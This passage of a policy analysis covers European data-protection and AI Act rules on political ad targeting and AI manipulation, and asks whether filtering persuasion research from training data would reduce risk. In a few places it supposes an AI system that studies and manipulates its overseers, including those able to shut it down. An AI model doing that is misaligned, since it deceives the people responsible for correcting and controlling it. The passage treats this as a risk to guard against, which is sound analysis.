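Consent cannot override the ban on profiling with sensitive data. The ban also applies when a company infers a sensitive trait from other information, even if its guess is wrong. Similar limits apply to the automated systems that decide who sees an advertisement. Campaigns may not use the personal data of anyone they know to be at least a year below voting age. Parties can still send newsletters to their members and subscribers, as long as they don't use personal data to select who gets which message.

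This line depends on the data a campaign uses, not on how many people it addresses, so it only resembles a line between populations and individuals. An online advertisement shown only to women aged 25 to 34 generally requires their consent, even if there are millions of them, because the campaign uses personal data to select them. A newspaper advertisement written for anxious parents doesn't require consent, because it doesn't use personal data to select its readers. For the same reason, a similar law would not have covered the tobacco companies' magazine advertisements, despite the psychological research behind them.

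The law restricts some kinds of large-group targeting that the population–individual rule has trouble classifying. For example, a European campaign cannot legally choose advertisements by people's party affiliation, because that is profiling by political opinion, but it can use their age if they consent.

The regulation's introductory text also suggests limiting advertisers to combining at most five categories of data. The gain in the advertising study by Tappin and colleagues came from a single characteristic, so that limit would not have reduced it.

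Companies have found the regulation hard to apply. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, is preparing guidelines. Before a public meeting in March 2026, the EDPB (2026) asked companies and other interested groups how the market separates "permissible personalisation" from "prohibited profiling". Its *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026) describes no settled answer. Participants disagreed, for example, about whether campaigns could use IP addresses to estimate where people live.

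Some speakers said political targeting increasingly relies on values and personality traits inferred from people's writing style or consumption habits. Supporters of the population–individual rule worry about this kind of psychographic targeting. Others reported that many platforms and publishers had reduced or stopped political advertising because that was the easiest way to comply with the law. The law may therefore have reduced targeting partly by reducing online political advertising overall, including for small local campaigns.

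### Banning manipulation by AI

The EU's AI Act restricts conduct directly. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make informed decisions. It also bans systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans protect individuals as well as groups, so they don't depend on a line between the two.

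Akbulut and colleagues point out that the bans apply only if the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. They might not cover a chatbot that tricks someone into buying a useless supplement. Skladany criticises the Act for tolerating addictive design below this threshold. Akbulut and colleagues argue that pre-release tests of a model should look for attempts at manipulation as well as harmful results, because developers can observe the attempts in advance. They also note that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

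These bans have applied since February 2025 and remained in force in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, delaying the requirements for high-risk systems. According to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment did not weaken any rule already in force and increased the number of banned practices from eight to ten. The new bans cover child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people who have not consented. They took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

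There is little evidence yet of how well the bans on manipulation work. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary written before August 2026, mentions no formal enforcement actions over banned practices. The EU AI Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so some scientific AI systems could fall outside it.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced general-purpose models comply with the EU AI Act. Its drafters expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies following the code must always assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

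The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". It lists persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as methods. The definition covers both an operator who misleads a country with one message and a system that studies the few people who can shut it down. A developer who removed only individual-targeting knowledge would still have to assess the risk of mass persuasion.

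### What European law leaves to a filter

These European rules govern what people do with data and AI systems. None of them forbids training a model on the tobacco companies' research or a counselling manual. A campaign breaks the advertising law when it uses someone's data without permission. Filtering the AI system's training data would not change whether the campaign had broken that law.

The laws take some account of training. The Commission's code lists filtering training data as an example of a safety measure, though it mentions data that could give a model undesirable tendencies, not knowledge about people. It also requires safety measures to withstand attempts to defeat them, such as fine-tuning. A filter for persuasion research would resist such attempts poorly because the removed text is easy to obtain.

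The July 2026 amendments list "data cleaning" among possible safeguards against sexual images made without consent. But they also specify that the ban should not stop developers from building systems technically able to generate images. The ban applies to selling or using a system for the prohibited purpose, or selling one that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably produces such images.

A developer also couldn't turn these laws into instructions for a filter. Targeting is legal or illegal depending on where the data came from and whether the person agreed, and the legality of manipulation depends partly on the harm it causes. A research paper on matching messages to personalities contains none of these facts about its future use, so the filter would have to judge what someone might do with the paper, as the use reading of the population–individual rule already requires.

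Laws work best against people and companies that fear punishment. They can deter an advertising firm or a political party, both of which the population–individual rule hardly affects, but a foreign government running a secret campaign may ignore them. They also do little to deter an AI system that manipulates its overseers on its own initiative, because the system can't be fined. Its developer might be liable, but punishment after a successful deception could come too late. Developers can guard against such deception by limiting what the system learns about its overseers, without anyone having to sort the research literature.

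### Comparing the options

| Option | Is the line principled? | Can anyone apply it? | Does it match the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population–individual rule | Partly, but the difference is one of degree | Only by judging the possible uses of each passage | Best for overseers the system knows slightly; poor for mass persuasion |
| Removing whole fields | Weakly, because fields don't follow possible misuse | Most easily, though with heavy losses | Covers well-known biases but misses much of counselling and marketing |
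| Dividing by manner of influence | Yes, because it follows the definition of manipulation | Poorly for research papers, better for a system's replies | Covers groups and individuals but leaves ordinary persuasion |
| Knowledge localisation | Depends on the criterion the developer chooses | Tested only on small models and more distinct subjects | Preserves good uses, but the complete version remains dangerous |
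| Limits on personal data and conduct | Yes, because they depend on consent and harm | Already law in Europe, but hard to interpret | Good for lawful companies; for overseers, depends on the developer's own limits |

Consent, honesty and harm separate acceptable influence from manipulation better than audience size does, so lines based on them are the easiest to justify. They are also the hardest to apply to training data, because they depend on the facts of a particular attempt to influence someone. Removing a whole field avoids the need to judge those facts, but it also discards a great deal of harmless research.

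A developer could also combine these options. It could use localisation to set aside clear examples of individual-targeting knowledge, such as questionnaires with their scoring keys, and leave disputed research in the main part of the model. It could then check the system's replies for deception and limit the personal data the system receives. Mistakes in sorting the research would then matter less, because the developer could restore missing knowledge for trusted users and would not be relying on its absence to keep everyone else safe.
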